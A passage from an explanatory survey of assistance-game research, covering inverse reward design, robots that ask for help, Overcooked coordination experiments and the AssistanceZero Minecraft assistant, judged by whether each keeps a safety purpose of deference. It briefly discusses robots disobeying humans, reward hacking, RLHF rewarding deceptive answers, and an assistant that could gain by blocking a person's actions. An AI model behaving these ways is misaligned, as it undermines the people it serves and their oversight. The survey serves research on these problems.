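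Milli and colleagues keep the safety purpose, naming catastrophic threats to humanity among the dangers of highly capable systems that disobey, but they change the argument for deference. Uncertainty about the human's preferences, θ, isn't enough to make the robot obey, since the best robot disobeys while it is still unsure. Their robot instead falls back on obeying the human when its whole model looks wrong. They recommend that robots err towards obedience for now and decide for themselves in the long term.

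### A reward function as evidence

The designer who writes a robot's reward function is usually absent when the robot uses it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps with dirt and grass. When the robot later encounters lava, which she never thought about, it may drive in if it takes her function literally.

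Inverse reward design treats the reward function the designer wrote as evidence about what she wants. The robot assumes that she probably chose a function that leads to behaviour she actually wants in the environment where she tested it. If w is her true reward, the probability that she writes a given function is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is the value, under w, of the behaviour that the function produces on the test maps. No test map contained lava, so a true reward that punishes lava explains her choice as well as one that ignores it, and the robot ends up confident about grass but unsure about lava.

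Uncertainty about the lava's reward won't by itself keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each dirt cell has a reward of −1, and the robot assigns equal probability to a lava cell having a reward of +1, 0 or −10. A short route crosses three dirt cells and one lava cell, and a detour crosses eight dirt cells.

| How the robot values lava | Short route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literally, at the 0 that Alice's function happens to give | −3 | −8 | Short route |
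| At the average of its belief, −3 | −6 | −8 | Short route |
| At the worst value it considers, −10 | −13 | −8 | Detour |

A robot in an assistance game maximises the expected payoff, so if it can't learn any more, it acts like the averaging robot and drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that averaging would ignore the uncertainty they had computed, and they have the robot plan for the worst case instead. The robot's caution therefore comes from a separate rule about risk.

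They tested this in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had no reliable value for it. In another, two sensors had always agreed during training but disagreed about lava, which one of them classed as the target. In both versions, the cautious robot entered the lava much less often than the literal one. It also avoided lava when each cell was only a list of fifty numbers and nobody had built a lava detector. Both robots did worse when Alice's reward depended instead on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to infer her wishes from behaviour planned on terrain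 that was already classified. It had to find a reward based on the raw numbers that matched this behaviour, as well as work out how unsure to be about that reward. Finding a matching reward is much easier when Alice's own reward depends directly on the raw numbers.

Planning for the worst case requires a point of comparison, and the choice affects what an unsure robot does. If the starting position counts as zero, a very unsure robot stays where it is, which is the closest the experiment comes to waiting for a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by comparing each option with the average conditions of the training maps, which steers the robot towards familiar terrain.

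The robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They expect to solve this mainly by having the robot ask the designer follow-up questions. The experiment had no human participants, and the method still needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) build on the same inference, and the later paper describes the cautious policy as one that prefers states where the possible rewards vary little.

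This is AI safety research by ordinary standards. It cites the off-switch game and addresses side effects and reward hacking, in which a machine scores well without doing what its designer wanted. But when the robot in the experiment is in doubt, it chooses the safest path itself instead of letting a person decide, so by the three tests its safety purpose is diluted. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the designer a role again, through schemes that change the robot's incentives over time. He argues for them by showing that, under general conditions, a machine that optimises any fixed and incomplete reward can cause arbitrarily large losses.

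### Robots that ask

By 2023, many robots planned with large language models, which can turn an instruction into a series of steps but often state wrong answers with confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. The paper's system, KnowNo, decides whether the robot should act or ask.

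The language model first proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. These probabilities aren't reliable on their own, so Ren and colleagues calibrate them with conformal prediction, a statistical method. They collect 400 example situations with known right answers and check how much probability the model gives each right answer. They use these results to set a threshold that the right answer passes as often as the user requires. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option above the threshold. It acts if there is only one and asks a person to choose if there are several.

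Suppose the user wants the robot to succeed 85 per cent of the time. In about 85 per cent of the examples, the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.2, so the threshold is roughly 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both are above the threshold and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.9, only that bowl is above the threshold and the robot goes ahead.

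The success rate is guaranteed even if the model's probabilities are poor, though a poor model leaves more options above the threshold, so the robot asks for help more often. In simulation and on real robots, KnowNo met its targets while asking for 10 to 24 per cent less help than the methods it was compared with. The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same distribution as the examples, so it does not cover Alice's lava. The person must also answer correctly, much as the human in the original off-switch game must.

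The fifth option partly solves the problem that made the robot arms fail. If the right action isn't on the list, the robot can say so and the person can supply it, provided the model gives the fifth option enough probability. But KnowNo doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. In the off-switch game, the worse the bad outcome is, the more a robot gains by waiting. If the metal bowl had a probability of 0.03, KnowNo would put a bowl in the microwave without asking, whether the mistake would spoil someone's lunch or start a fire.

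With KnowNo, the goal is partly hidden because an instruction can fit several goals, and the robot asks a question when it is unsure. Ren and colleagues redirect the purpose from safety to making robots reliable with little supervision. The robot also defers for a different reason. It asks because its designers set a success rate and wrote a rule to meet it, whereas a robot in an assistance game asks because the answer is worth something to both players.

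Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, make safety the main purpose again. Fisac had helped develop the theory of teaching in assistance games, and both had worked with Bobu on the robot arm. Yet in their subtitle they trace the field they propose to generative AI and control systems safety. Control engineers model the feedback loop between a system's decisions and its environment, and can certify that the system stays within safe limits. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that this approach has so far depended on hand-built representations and on rigid models of people that ignore context, and that generative AI could supply better ones. Their framework would carry over the idea that person and machine respond to each other. Like Nayebi's rule, however, a certificate of safe behaviour doesn't require the machine to doubt its goal.

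The separation also appears in teaching. Bajcsy's graduate course *Human Robot Interaction* (2025) lists learning from physical corrections under "Alignment" and robots that ask for help under "Safety & Uncertainty". Two systems from 2026, Lazarski and Fisac's block-building robot and Wang and colleagues' drone coach, don't combine the two either, since neither machine asks the person anything.

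## Cooking-game experiments on coordination with people

A robot that knows what a person wants still has to work alongside her. Most experiments on this problem use a cooking game that became the standard test. In it, both cooks know what to make, and the difficulty is making it together. Malik and colleagues had also tested their solver on cooking, but in their task only the human knew the recipe.

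### Two cooks in a small kitchen

In the 2016 video game Overcooked, players run a kitchen as a team. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) introduced a simplified version to test how well AI agents work with people. Two cooks share a grid, and at each time step each cook can move one square, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points, and they have 400 steps to deliver as many soups as they can. The game has five kitchen layouts.

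| Kitchen | What makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a small space and easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | One cook is better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver soup |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks block each other unless both go the same way round |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them round it |

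Two of the seven authors, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, also co-wrote the 2016 paper on assistance games. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI counted five of the seven among its researchers when it announced the cooking-game paper (CHAI, 2019).

### Why practice with a copy fails

Self-play, which trains an agent by having it play with copies of itself, had already produced programs that beat expert humans at Go and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues explain why that success doesn't carry over to a cooperative cooking game. A mistake by one player helps the other when they compete, but hurts both when they share a payoff. In their competitive example, an agent picks a move that earns it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it earns 7 when the human blunders. In their cooperative example, an agent that expects a perfect partner picks the move that could earn 8 points, but the human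 then makes the wrong move and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

Self-play also produces habits that an outsider has no way of knowing. Suppose two cooks in a ring-shaped kitchen make 10 soups if they walk in the same direction and none if they meet head on. An agent that practises with its copy might settle on clockwise. From then on, either copy would make no soup if it alone switched direction, so the agent gets almost no practice with an anticlockwise partner. It makes 10 soups with its copy, but if half of all people insist on anticlockwise, it averages 5 with people.

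Carroll and colleagues addressed this by training an agent with an imitation of a person. They recorded pairs of people playing and kept 12 to 17 games for each kitchen, dropping those in which the pair did worse than roughly what one person could have done alone. They used half of the games to train a neural network to predict what a person would do in a given situation, a method called behaviour cloning. The agent then practised with this imitation and learned how best to respond to it. They trained a second imitation on the other half of the games to stand in for an unfamiliar person in simulated tests.

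The imitation was crude and sometimes got stuck, so the researchers had it take a random action whenever it had stayed in one place for three steps. In most kitchens, an agent trained with the imitation from the start let it do all the cooking. The researchers therefore began with self-play and switched to the imitation gradually, except in Forced Coordination, where both cooks have to work to score.

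In simulation, self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the stand-in for a human player. Agents trained in groups of three, a method called population-based training, had the same problem. The agent trained with an imitation of human play did clearly better with the stand-in than both other kinds of agent.

Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each paired with one of the three kinds of agent. The agent trained on human play scored higher than the other two in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and waited for its soup while the person filled the other. On the ring, self-play agents kept walking into their human partners until the partners gave way.

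The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the awkward agents, which the stand-in couldn't do. Users of Javdani and colleagues' robot arm had adapted similarly, by steering less.

The result also depends on which games are counted. The researchers removed 41 rounds, some because they were incomplete and many because the person wasn't trying to cook. These people knew their partner was an AI and mostly watched it or got in its way, apparently to see what would break it. With those rounds restored, the advantage over population-based training remains significant, but the advantage over self-play falls just short (p = 0.06). Removing the rounds makes sense in a study of teamwork, but it also discards behaviour close to what a safety tester would do.

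### A goal that both players know

In terms of the 2016 definition, the cooking game has only one possible value of θ. The designers fixed the reward, the agent trained on it, and the person learns it from the instructions. Participants in *CooT* (2025), a later study of the same game, read that their goal was to "serve as many of the orders as you can". The agent has to predict how its partner will play, but it doesn't have to infer what she wants.

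Carroll and colleagues state a similar purpose. They want "agents that help people with the tasks they want to achieve, augmenting their capabilities", and they cite Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report on augmenting human intellect. The 2019 paper keeps only the short-term one of the 2016 paper's two motives, usefulness to the people who work with machines. It doesn't mention loss of control or cite the 2016 paper, although one of its funders was the Open Philanthropy Project, which had paid to start Russell's center. It fails all three tests, so the safety purpose is diluted.

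### Partners who differ from one another

Recording people is slow and expensive. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, asked whether an agent could learn to work with strangers without it. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination, because the agent gets no practice with the partner it will meet. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

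1. They train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random start, so that the agents settle on different habits. They save each agent as a beginner, when it is half as good as it will become, and when it has finished learning.
2. They train a new agent with all 96 saved partners. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The copies of training partners saved before the end of training mattered most. When the agent had trained with them, it and a simulated human delivered 10.6 soups per round, compared with 4.7 when its training partners were all experts. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0, because an agent trained only with experts hasn't learned to work with someone who wanders about. Adding more training partners helped up to about 32 and made little difference after that.

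Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute rounds each with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with any other agent, including one trained on human play with Carroll and colleagues' method. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, though its lead over the agent trained on human play was barely significant (p = 0.047). The Fictitious Co-Play agent used the two pots almost equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant noticed that some partners moved around her, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

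The comparison with human data may make the new method look slightly better than it is. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games in each kitchen, fewer than half as many as Carroll and colleagues, and their models imitating people performed worse than Carroll and colleagues' models in two of the five kitchens. Even so, the study showed that much of the benefit Carroll and colleagues had got from human recordings could be achieved without them.

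*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) deliberately trains partners to have different habits, instead of relying on random starts to produce variety. Twenty-five people played with four agents on the Coordination Ring layout. Only the agent trained with these partners helped participants score higher than they did with an expert human partner, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045).

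Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward function and that their agents aren't designed to infer human preferences in general. In a section on social impact, they discuss value alignment, cite Russell's book and say that nothing guarantees that the agent's behaviour fits its partner's preferences, intentions or welfare. They suggest using data on human preferences to adjust and filter agents before release. They therefore recognise the problem that assistance games were meant to solve, but leave it to a separate step after training. Their agent follows a person's lead on where to walk and which pot to use, but it has no way to learn that she wants something other than soup.

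### Players with preferences of their own

People don't always try to maximize their score. In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup earns more. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, found that the practice partners produced by Fictitious Co-Play had different habits but all ended up cooking only onions. If a person cooked tomatoes, an agent trained with them put onions in her pot and produced a worthless mixture.

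Yu and colleagues gave the practice partners hidden preferences. Their method, hidden-utility self-play, lists events in the game, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and gives each a random weight. Each set of weights describes an imaginary person. One agent learns to maximise the weighted total of these events while its partner learns to maximise the game's score. The researchers keep the imaginary people who behave most differently from one another, add ordinary partners to make a pool of 36, and train the final agent with all of them.

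They also prove that for any fixed way a person might play, some hidden reward makes it part of a stable solution to the game. This result is not very informative, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every way of playing equally good and so is enough to satisfy it. The practical value comes from the events that the designers choose by hand.

The table shows average scores with scripted partners that the agents had not met.

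| Scripted partner | Fictitious Co-Play | Hidden-utility self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Only puts tomatoes in pots (Distant Tomato) | 15.6 | 277.9 |
| Keeps putting onions on counters (Counter Circuit) | 63.7 | 107.5 |
| Keeps putting dishes on counters (Counter Circuit) | 57.0 | 78.5 |

Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, then played with the agents, first freely and later with instructions to score as high as possible. In free play they clearly preferred the new agent. When they played for points in Distant Tomato, it was the only agent that added tomatoes to a pot that already held some, about 1.4 times a round, and it spoiled fewer soups. In the two simpler onion kitchens it scored about the same as the others.

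As in an assistance game, one player has a reward that the other can't see, and Yu and colleagues cite the 2016 paper among models with hidden preferences. But in an assistance game the machine tries to maximise the hidden reward, while here it maximises the game's score whatever the person wants. It helps the tomato cook because finishing her soup earns points. The other two partners in the table show the difference. A person who keeps putting onions on the counters may like them there, and a machine in an assistance game that worked this out would help her do it. The agent trained by hidden-utility self-play gets better at delivering soup in spite of her. The person is modelled as having a hidden goal, but the agent isn't trained to serve it. Nothing makes the agent ask or stop, and Yu and colleagues' stated aim is to build assistive partners, so the safety purpose remains diluted.

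### What the kitchens measured

By 2025, researchers had begun to doubt that the game tested coordination at all. Carroll and colleagues had already noted that their imitation of a person behaved more erratically than a self-play partner, so an agent that practised with it might do better merely because it had seen more situations. They thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this with AI agents alone in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten agents separately and compared how each scored when paired with a copy of itself (self-play) and with the other nine (cross-play). They then repeated the training, but started practice rounds from situations collected when different agents played together. Each agent still practised only with itself, so the agents couldn't agree on shared habits.

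| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Wider range of situations: self-play | Wider range of situations: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

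In two kitchens, separately trained agents already worked well together. In the others, most of the failure came from unfamiliar situations. An agent whose partner left a dish somewhere unusual might stand in a corner, though it had learned every step of making soup. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. That conclusion is a little strong for the ring and the Counter Circuit, where cross-play scores remained about a quarter below self-play scores. Because no people took part, the experiment doesn't show how much of the difficulty with human partners also comes from unfamiliar situations.

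Their replacement, also called OvercookedV2, limits how far each cook can see and varies the recipe. In several kitchens, only one cook can see which recipe to make. In some of these, the other cook has to infer it from the ingredients the first puts in the pot, and in others a button reveals it for a small loss of points. Wider training no longer solves the problem. In one kitchen where agents have to infer the recipe from ingredients, ordinary self-play agents scored 172 with copies of themselves and 36 with strangers, and wider training raised the score with strangers only to 112. In a kitchen where the cooks could learn the recipe only from whether a delivery succeeded, self-play agents scored 145 with copies of themselves and −81 with strangers, because wrong dishes lose points.

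This restores most of the structure of an assistance game, because one cook has to learn from the other's actions what will earn them both points. Pressing the button resembles asking a question, with a penalty for asking. But the agents found ways to avoid the penalty, such as placing an ingredient on a counter as a private signal that an unfamiliar partner couldn't understand. Gessler and colleagues aim to improve teamwork, so their new kitchens redirect the original idea where a cook can resolve its doubt by pressing the button, and dilute it where a cook can only guess.

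### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Carroll and colleagues had also wanted to train one agent on arbitrary kitchens, because they thought self-play might then produce habits closer to human ones. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Their agent practises only with itself, but in a different kitchen each time.

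The first test was a simple puzzle in which two agents must stand on different green squares, in either arrangement. Ordinary self-play agents learned one arrangement and failed with unfamiliar partners that had learned the other. An agent trained with the squares and starting positions shuffled scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout it had never seen, where a perfect partner would score 0.955. In the cooking game, people scored higher with an agent trained this way than with agents trained with many partners, and rated it a better collaborator than any of the alternatives.

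Jha and colleagues believe that variety teaches an agent general norms of cooperation. Gessler and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation, that an agent trained in many kitchens is less often in an unfamiliar situation. The cooking results fit both explanations. Jha and colleagues call zero-shot coordination "a critical component of human-compatible AI", and the term "human-compatible" also appears in the names of Russell's book and his center. But their agent trains on the same reward function in every kitchen and never has to find out what its partner wants.

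Other researchers have taken the same approach. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) trains agents on 6,000 generated kitchens and tests them in five new ones with an imitation of a human player. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the kitchens and the partners. Each of its 73 participants played with six kinds of agent in one of two kitchens from the original set, then rated whether the agent had adapted to them, got in their way or frustrated them.

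Researchers still use the original game despite the criticism. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played it with agents that had trained with deliberately imperfect partners, and the researchers counted collisions per soup delivered. *NestRL* (2026) uses a version with several recipes, in which the cooks must agree on one and prepare it together. Any of the recipes earns the reward, so the cooks are again choosing between conventions, like walking clockwise or anticlockwise, rather than working out what one of them prefers.

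*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) presents software for running such games in a web browser. It also reports a study in which people who played with an AI tended to take over delivering finished dishes and leave the onions to the AI. The team's total score stayed the same, so a high score can hide a shift in who does what. The game's reward also doesn't depend on whether the person likes her share of the work, so the agent has no incentive to take that into account.

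Some cooking-game experiments now use language models. *DuoCook* (2026) lists several systems, including ProAgent, which uses a language model to infer a teammate's intentions, and Collab-Overcooked, in which the players have different knowledge and can communicate. In DuoCook itself, a single model receives a picture of the kitchen and controls both cooks. This tests planning and vision, but the model has no separate partner whose intentions it must infer.

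### Whether coordination is itself a safety problem

There is a good argument that the three tests are too strict for this work. A machine in an assistance game has to learn what a person wants and also act well alongside her. Training a neural network to do both at once is hard, so researchers can reasonably fix the goal and study coordination alone. What they learn about people should also help machines learn what people want, because a machine that assumes people are copies of itself will misread their goals. Milli and Dragan's robot did this when it mistook an ordinary walker for someone trying to teach it. Carroll and colleagues' agents made the same kind of mistake about walking round a ring, and their experiment shows how much a rough model of real people can help.

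The argument against is that fixing the goal removes the reason to defer. In the off-switch game, a robot that already knows what its action is worth gains nothing by waiting for a person to decide. An agent trained in the cooking game is always in that position. If a person blocks the doorway, a poor agent pushes against her and a good one walks around her, but neither treats this as a sign that it should stop making soup.

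Better coordination doesn't fix a wrong goal, and it could make one more harmful, because a machine that predicts people well is also better at working around them. In a harmless example, an agent trained with hidden-utility self-play delivered more soup while its partner kept cluttering the counters. That is good only if the score is what the person cares about, which the method assumes.

Both arguments can be right, because the first is about what coordination research could contribute and the second is about what it contributes on its own. The work supports the safety purpose only if someone restores the hidden goal and has the machine work toward it. Most of the studies here instead kept the score fixed and varied the partner or the kitchen, which is easier to measure and lets researchers compare results. OvercookedV2 hides the recipe from one cook, but the game draws it at random from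 a list, so it doesn't reflect anyone's preference. Separately, researchers have trained assistants in the building game Minecraft that have to infer what their user is trying to make.

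## Simulated assistants that learn a user's goal at scale

The cooking-game researchers told every player the goal, which made their agents much easier to train. Working out the goal as well is harder, and for years researchers solved that problem only in small games. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that most earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer, small flat grids, and aims such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Their own game, set in Minecraft, has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. They present it as a step towards replacing the method that companies now use to train AI assistants.

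### Learning first, or learning while acting

That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

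In RLHF, a person rates the model's work instead of acting alongside it. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this can reward deception, because people may approve an answer that only looks helpful. They also note that annotators usually judge one reply at a time, so a model gains little from asking a question whose benefit comes several messages later. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* similarly argues that such ratings tend to neglect a decision's later effects.

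Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) had made the more general case in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, presented at NeurIPS. They compare assistance with reward learning, the family of methods that includes RLHF. A reward learner has one part that estimates what the person wants and another that acts on the estimate. An assistive agent uses a single policy for both, so it can plan around what it expects to learn.

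One of their examples is a robot that has to bake a pie. It must make the dough, add an apple, blueberry or cherry filling, and bake the result, but it doesn't know which filling the person likes and can't ask her yet. Suppose that the dough takes two steps, and filling and baking take one each. The person comes home after two steps, and a question takes one step. The right pie is worth 10, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each step costs 1. (The numbers are for illustration.)

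| What the robot does | Steps | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses a filling and bakes at once | 4 | 10/3 − 4 = −0.67 |
| Waits, asks, then starts the pie | 7 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| Makes the dough, asks, then fills and bakes | 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

The last robot does best because every pie needs dough. It can make the dough before it learns which pie the user wants, and postpone the steps that depend on that choice. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts can't do this.

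A single policy also lets the robot ask a question only when the answer matters. In another of their kitchens, some apples may have worms, and the person may care how the robot disposes of those apples. The robot asks only if it finds a wormy one. In both kitchens, the robot asks because it is unsure of the goal and the answer is useful to both players. Russell relied on this link between uncertainty and deference.

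### Why the games stayed small

Planning around future learning makes the problem much harder to solve. Shah and colleagues showed that once the person's way of behaving is fixed, finding the best assistant means solving a POMDP. Exact methods can do this for a handful of recipes but not for the varied goals of real users. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes the same obstacle in an attempt to build a similar cooperative game. Simulating a person was easy, but finding the robot's best policy was hard because the robot had to track far more hidden information than the single reward parameter of the 2016 game.

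The assistant also needs a good model of the person, or it will misread her. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) shows this in a simple problem where someone chooses repeatedly among options while still learning which she likes. Across 100,000 simulated runs, assistance helped most kinds of learner when the robot modelled their learning correctly. When the robot assumed that the person already knew her preferences and made only random mistakes, the pair could do worse than she would have done alone.

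### Building a house that the assistant can't see

In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a person builds a house from a blueprint, and the assistant sees the blocks and her actions but not the blueprint. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. At every step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The reward parameter θ is the finished house. The houses come from a dataset of houses that people built for an earlier study, so nearly all of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements never occur. The assistant can therefore learn what houses tend to look like, but it still has to help build houses it has never seen.

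Both players earn 1 point when either of them places or breaks a block correctly and lose 1 when either does so wrongly. If the assistant assigns probability p to a block belonging in a cell, placing it there earns 2p − 1 points on average. That is 0.8 when p is 0.9 and −0.4 when p is 0.3, so an unsure assistant does better to wait for the person's next move. It can still dig a foundation early, since that takes very little knowledge of the house. Breaking a wrongly placed block wins back the point that placing it lost, so a corrected mistake only wastes time.

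Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard form of trial-and-error learning. It easily learned to build houses that it could see, but it gave no help when the house was hidden. The person's moves also affect the shared score, and a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks usually lowered the score, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. This inaction came from a failure to learn, though it might look like deference.

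They then tried rewarding the assistant for its own blocks only, which helped slightly. In a footnote, they warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself, an incentive it doesn't have when it shares the whole reward.

### Predicting the goal and then planning

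Their solution, also called AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the result and value of each move. In an assistance game, the result depends on what the person does next and the value depends on her hidden goal, so the network has to predict her next action and her goal.

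The network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs: a probability for each action the assistant might take, an estimate of the reward still to come, a prediction of the house, and a prediction of the person's next action. The search then repeats these steps many times before each move:

1. Pick an action for the assistant that looks good or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw the person's action from the network's prediction.
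3. Work out where the blocks would be, and average the reward over the predicted houses.
4. On reaching a situation that the search hasn't met before, have the network estimate its value and use that to update the moves that led there.

The assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often. The network predicts the house again after each simulated move, so the plan accounts for what the assistant would learn from the person. Javdani's robot arm planned as if it would know the goal at the next step, so its plans gave no value to actions that would help it learn the goal.

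The network's prediction of the house is a compressed belief about which house the user wants. A full belief would need a probability for each of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, so the network instead gives a probability for each block type in each cell, which takes 11,000 numbers. These are enough to estimate the value of a single block, but they can't represent that a roof is either all stone or all wood. The network compensates by updating its prediction as soon as the first roof block appears.

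The table shows results on 1,000 games with unseen houses and a simulated person who imitates real players.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's block actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the network's memory of the person's earlier moves, AssistanceZero's contribution fell to about zero. After training, though, the assistant did just as well without search, taking its actions straight from the network, with 80.2 per cent of the house completed. Running it this way takes less computation, but the explicit prediction of the house no longer feeds into the choice of action, so a person could inspect that prediction without learning for certain why the assistant acted.

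### Which simulated person to practise with

To train the assistant, the researchers had to simulate a person who plays thousands of games. They recorded only 18 building sessions by five people. In half of the sessions, an experienced player helped but couldn't see the blueprint. The researchers then compared eight versions of the simulated person by how well each predicted real players' actions and how fast each built alone.

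| Simulated person | Prediction error (lower is better) | Built after 5 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, trained to score well | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The skilled builder was far faster than a real person and behaved unlike one. The plain imitation model predicted single moves best, but its small errors added up and it fell behind. piKL, a method that combines imitation with search, produced a builder about as fast as a person. Assistants trained with piKL builders also worked best with the other simulated people, and those trained with the score-maximisers worked worst. Carroll and colleagues had seen something similar in a kitchen game.

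The simulated person does not change while the assistant trains, so she is part of the environment, as in Fern's 2007 model. The two players therefore never learn to teach and understand each other as they would in a full solution of the 2016 game. This simplification accounts for part of the gain in scale.

### Against other assistants, and with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues also built two assistants for comparison, modelled on commercial ones. One learned to predict what a builder would do next and acted only when it was confident, like a code-completion tool. They then fine-tuned the other with supervised learning on the recordings of the human helper. With the piKL builder, the first assistant cut the builder's block actions from 245 to 240 and the second cut them to 241. AssistanceZero cut them to 179 and built 26 per cent of the house. Every pair completed between 90 and 93 per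 cent of the house, so the benefit was in saved effort.

The paper offers assistance games as an alternative to RLHF but doesn't test RLHF itself. It explains that RLHF has people compare single replies, and nobody could judge whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up. It adds that fine-tuning alone often comes close to RLHF in language models. Both points are fair, but the experiment doesn't show that an assistance game outperforms RLHF.

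Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varied order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They weren't told anything about their partners. They needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

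Participants were most impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. Bajcsy's robot arm similarly learned from being pushed, but it adjusted a few weights that its designers had chosen, while this assistant inferred the shape of a house.

AssistanceZero preserves the safety purpose by the three tests, since the goal is hidden and the network tracks it, the assistant does better by holding back when unsure, and it gives way to corrections. The paper's impact statement cites Russell's argument that assistance games could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI. Most of the paper is about making assistants helpful and honest, though, and the game never makes deference difficult. The assistant has no off switch to protect or disable and no way to ask a question,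 and anyone can undo its mistakes. The test houses also come from the same dataset as the training houses, so the study doesn't cover Carey's case, which here would be a person who wants to build something very different from those houses.

### Helping without guessing the goal

Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, two inventors of the assistance game, also worked on an assistant that does not infer the person's goal. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) start from the assistance game but argue that inference can fail when the machine's model of the person is wrong. Their assistant instead tries to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can change what happens next.

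On their project page, Du and colleagues give the example of a person facing four closed doors. Door A is too small for her, and D leads to the same place as C. A robot that infers goals may wrongly decide that she wants B and open only that door. If each action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can reach. Counting only the places behind the doors, opening B lets her reach one place, for log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment, and opening B and C lets her reach two, for 1 bit. Opening A and D as well adds no empowerment because she can still reach only two places.

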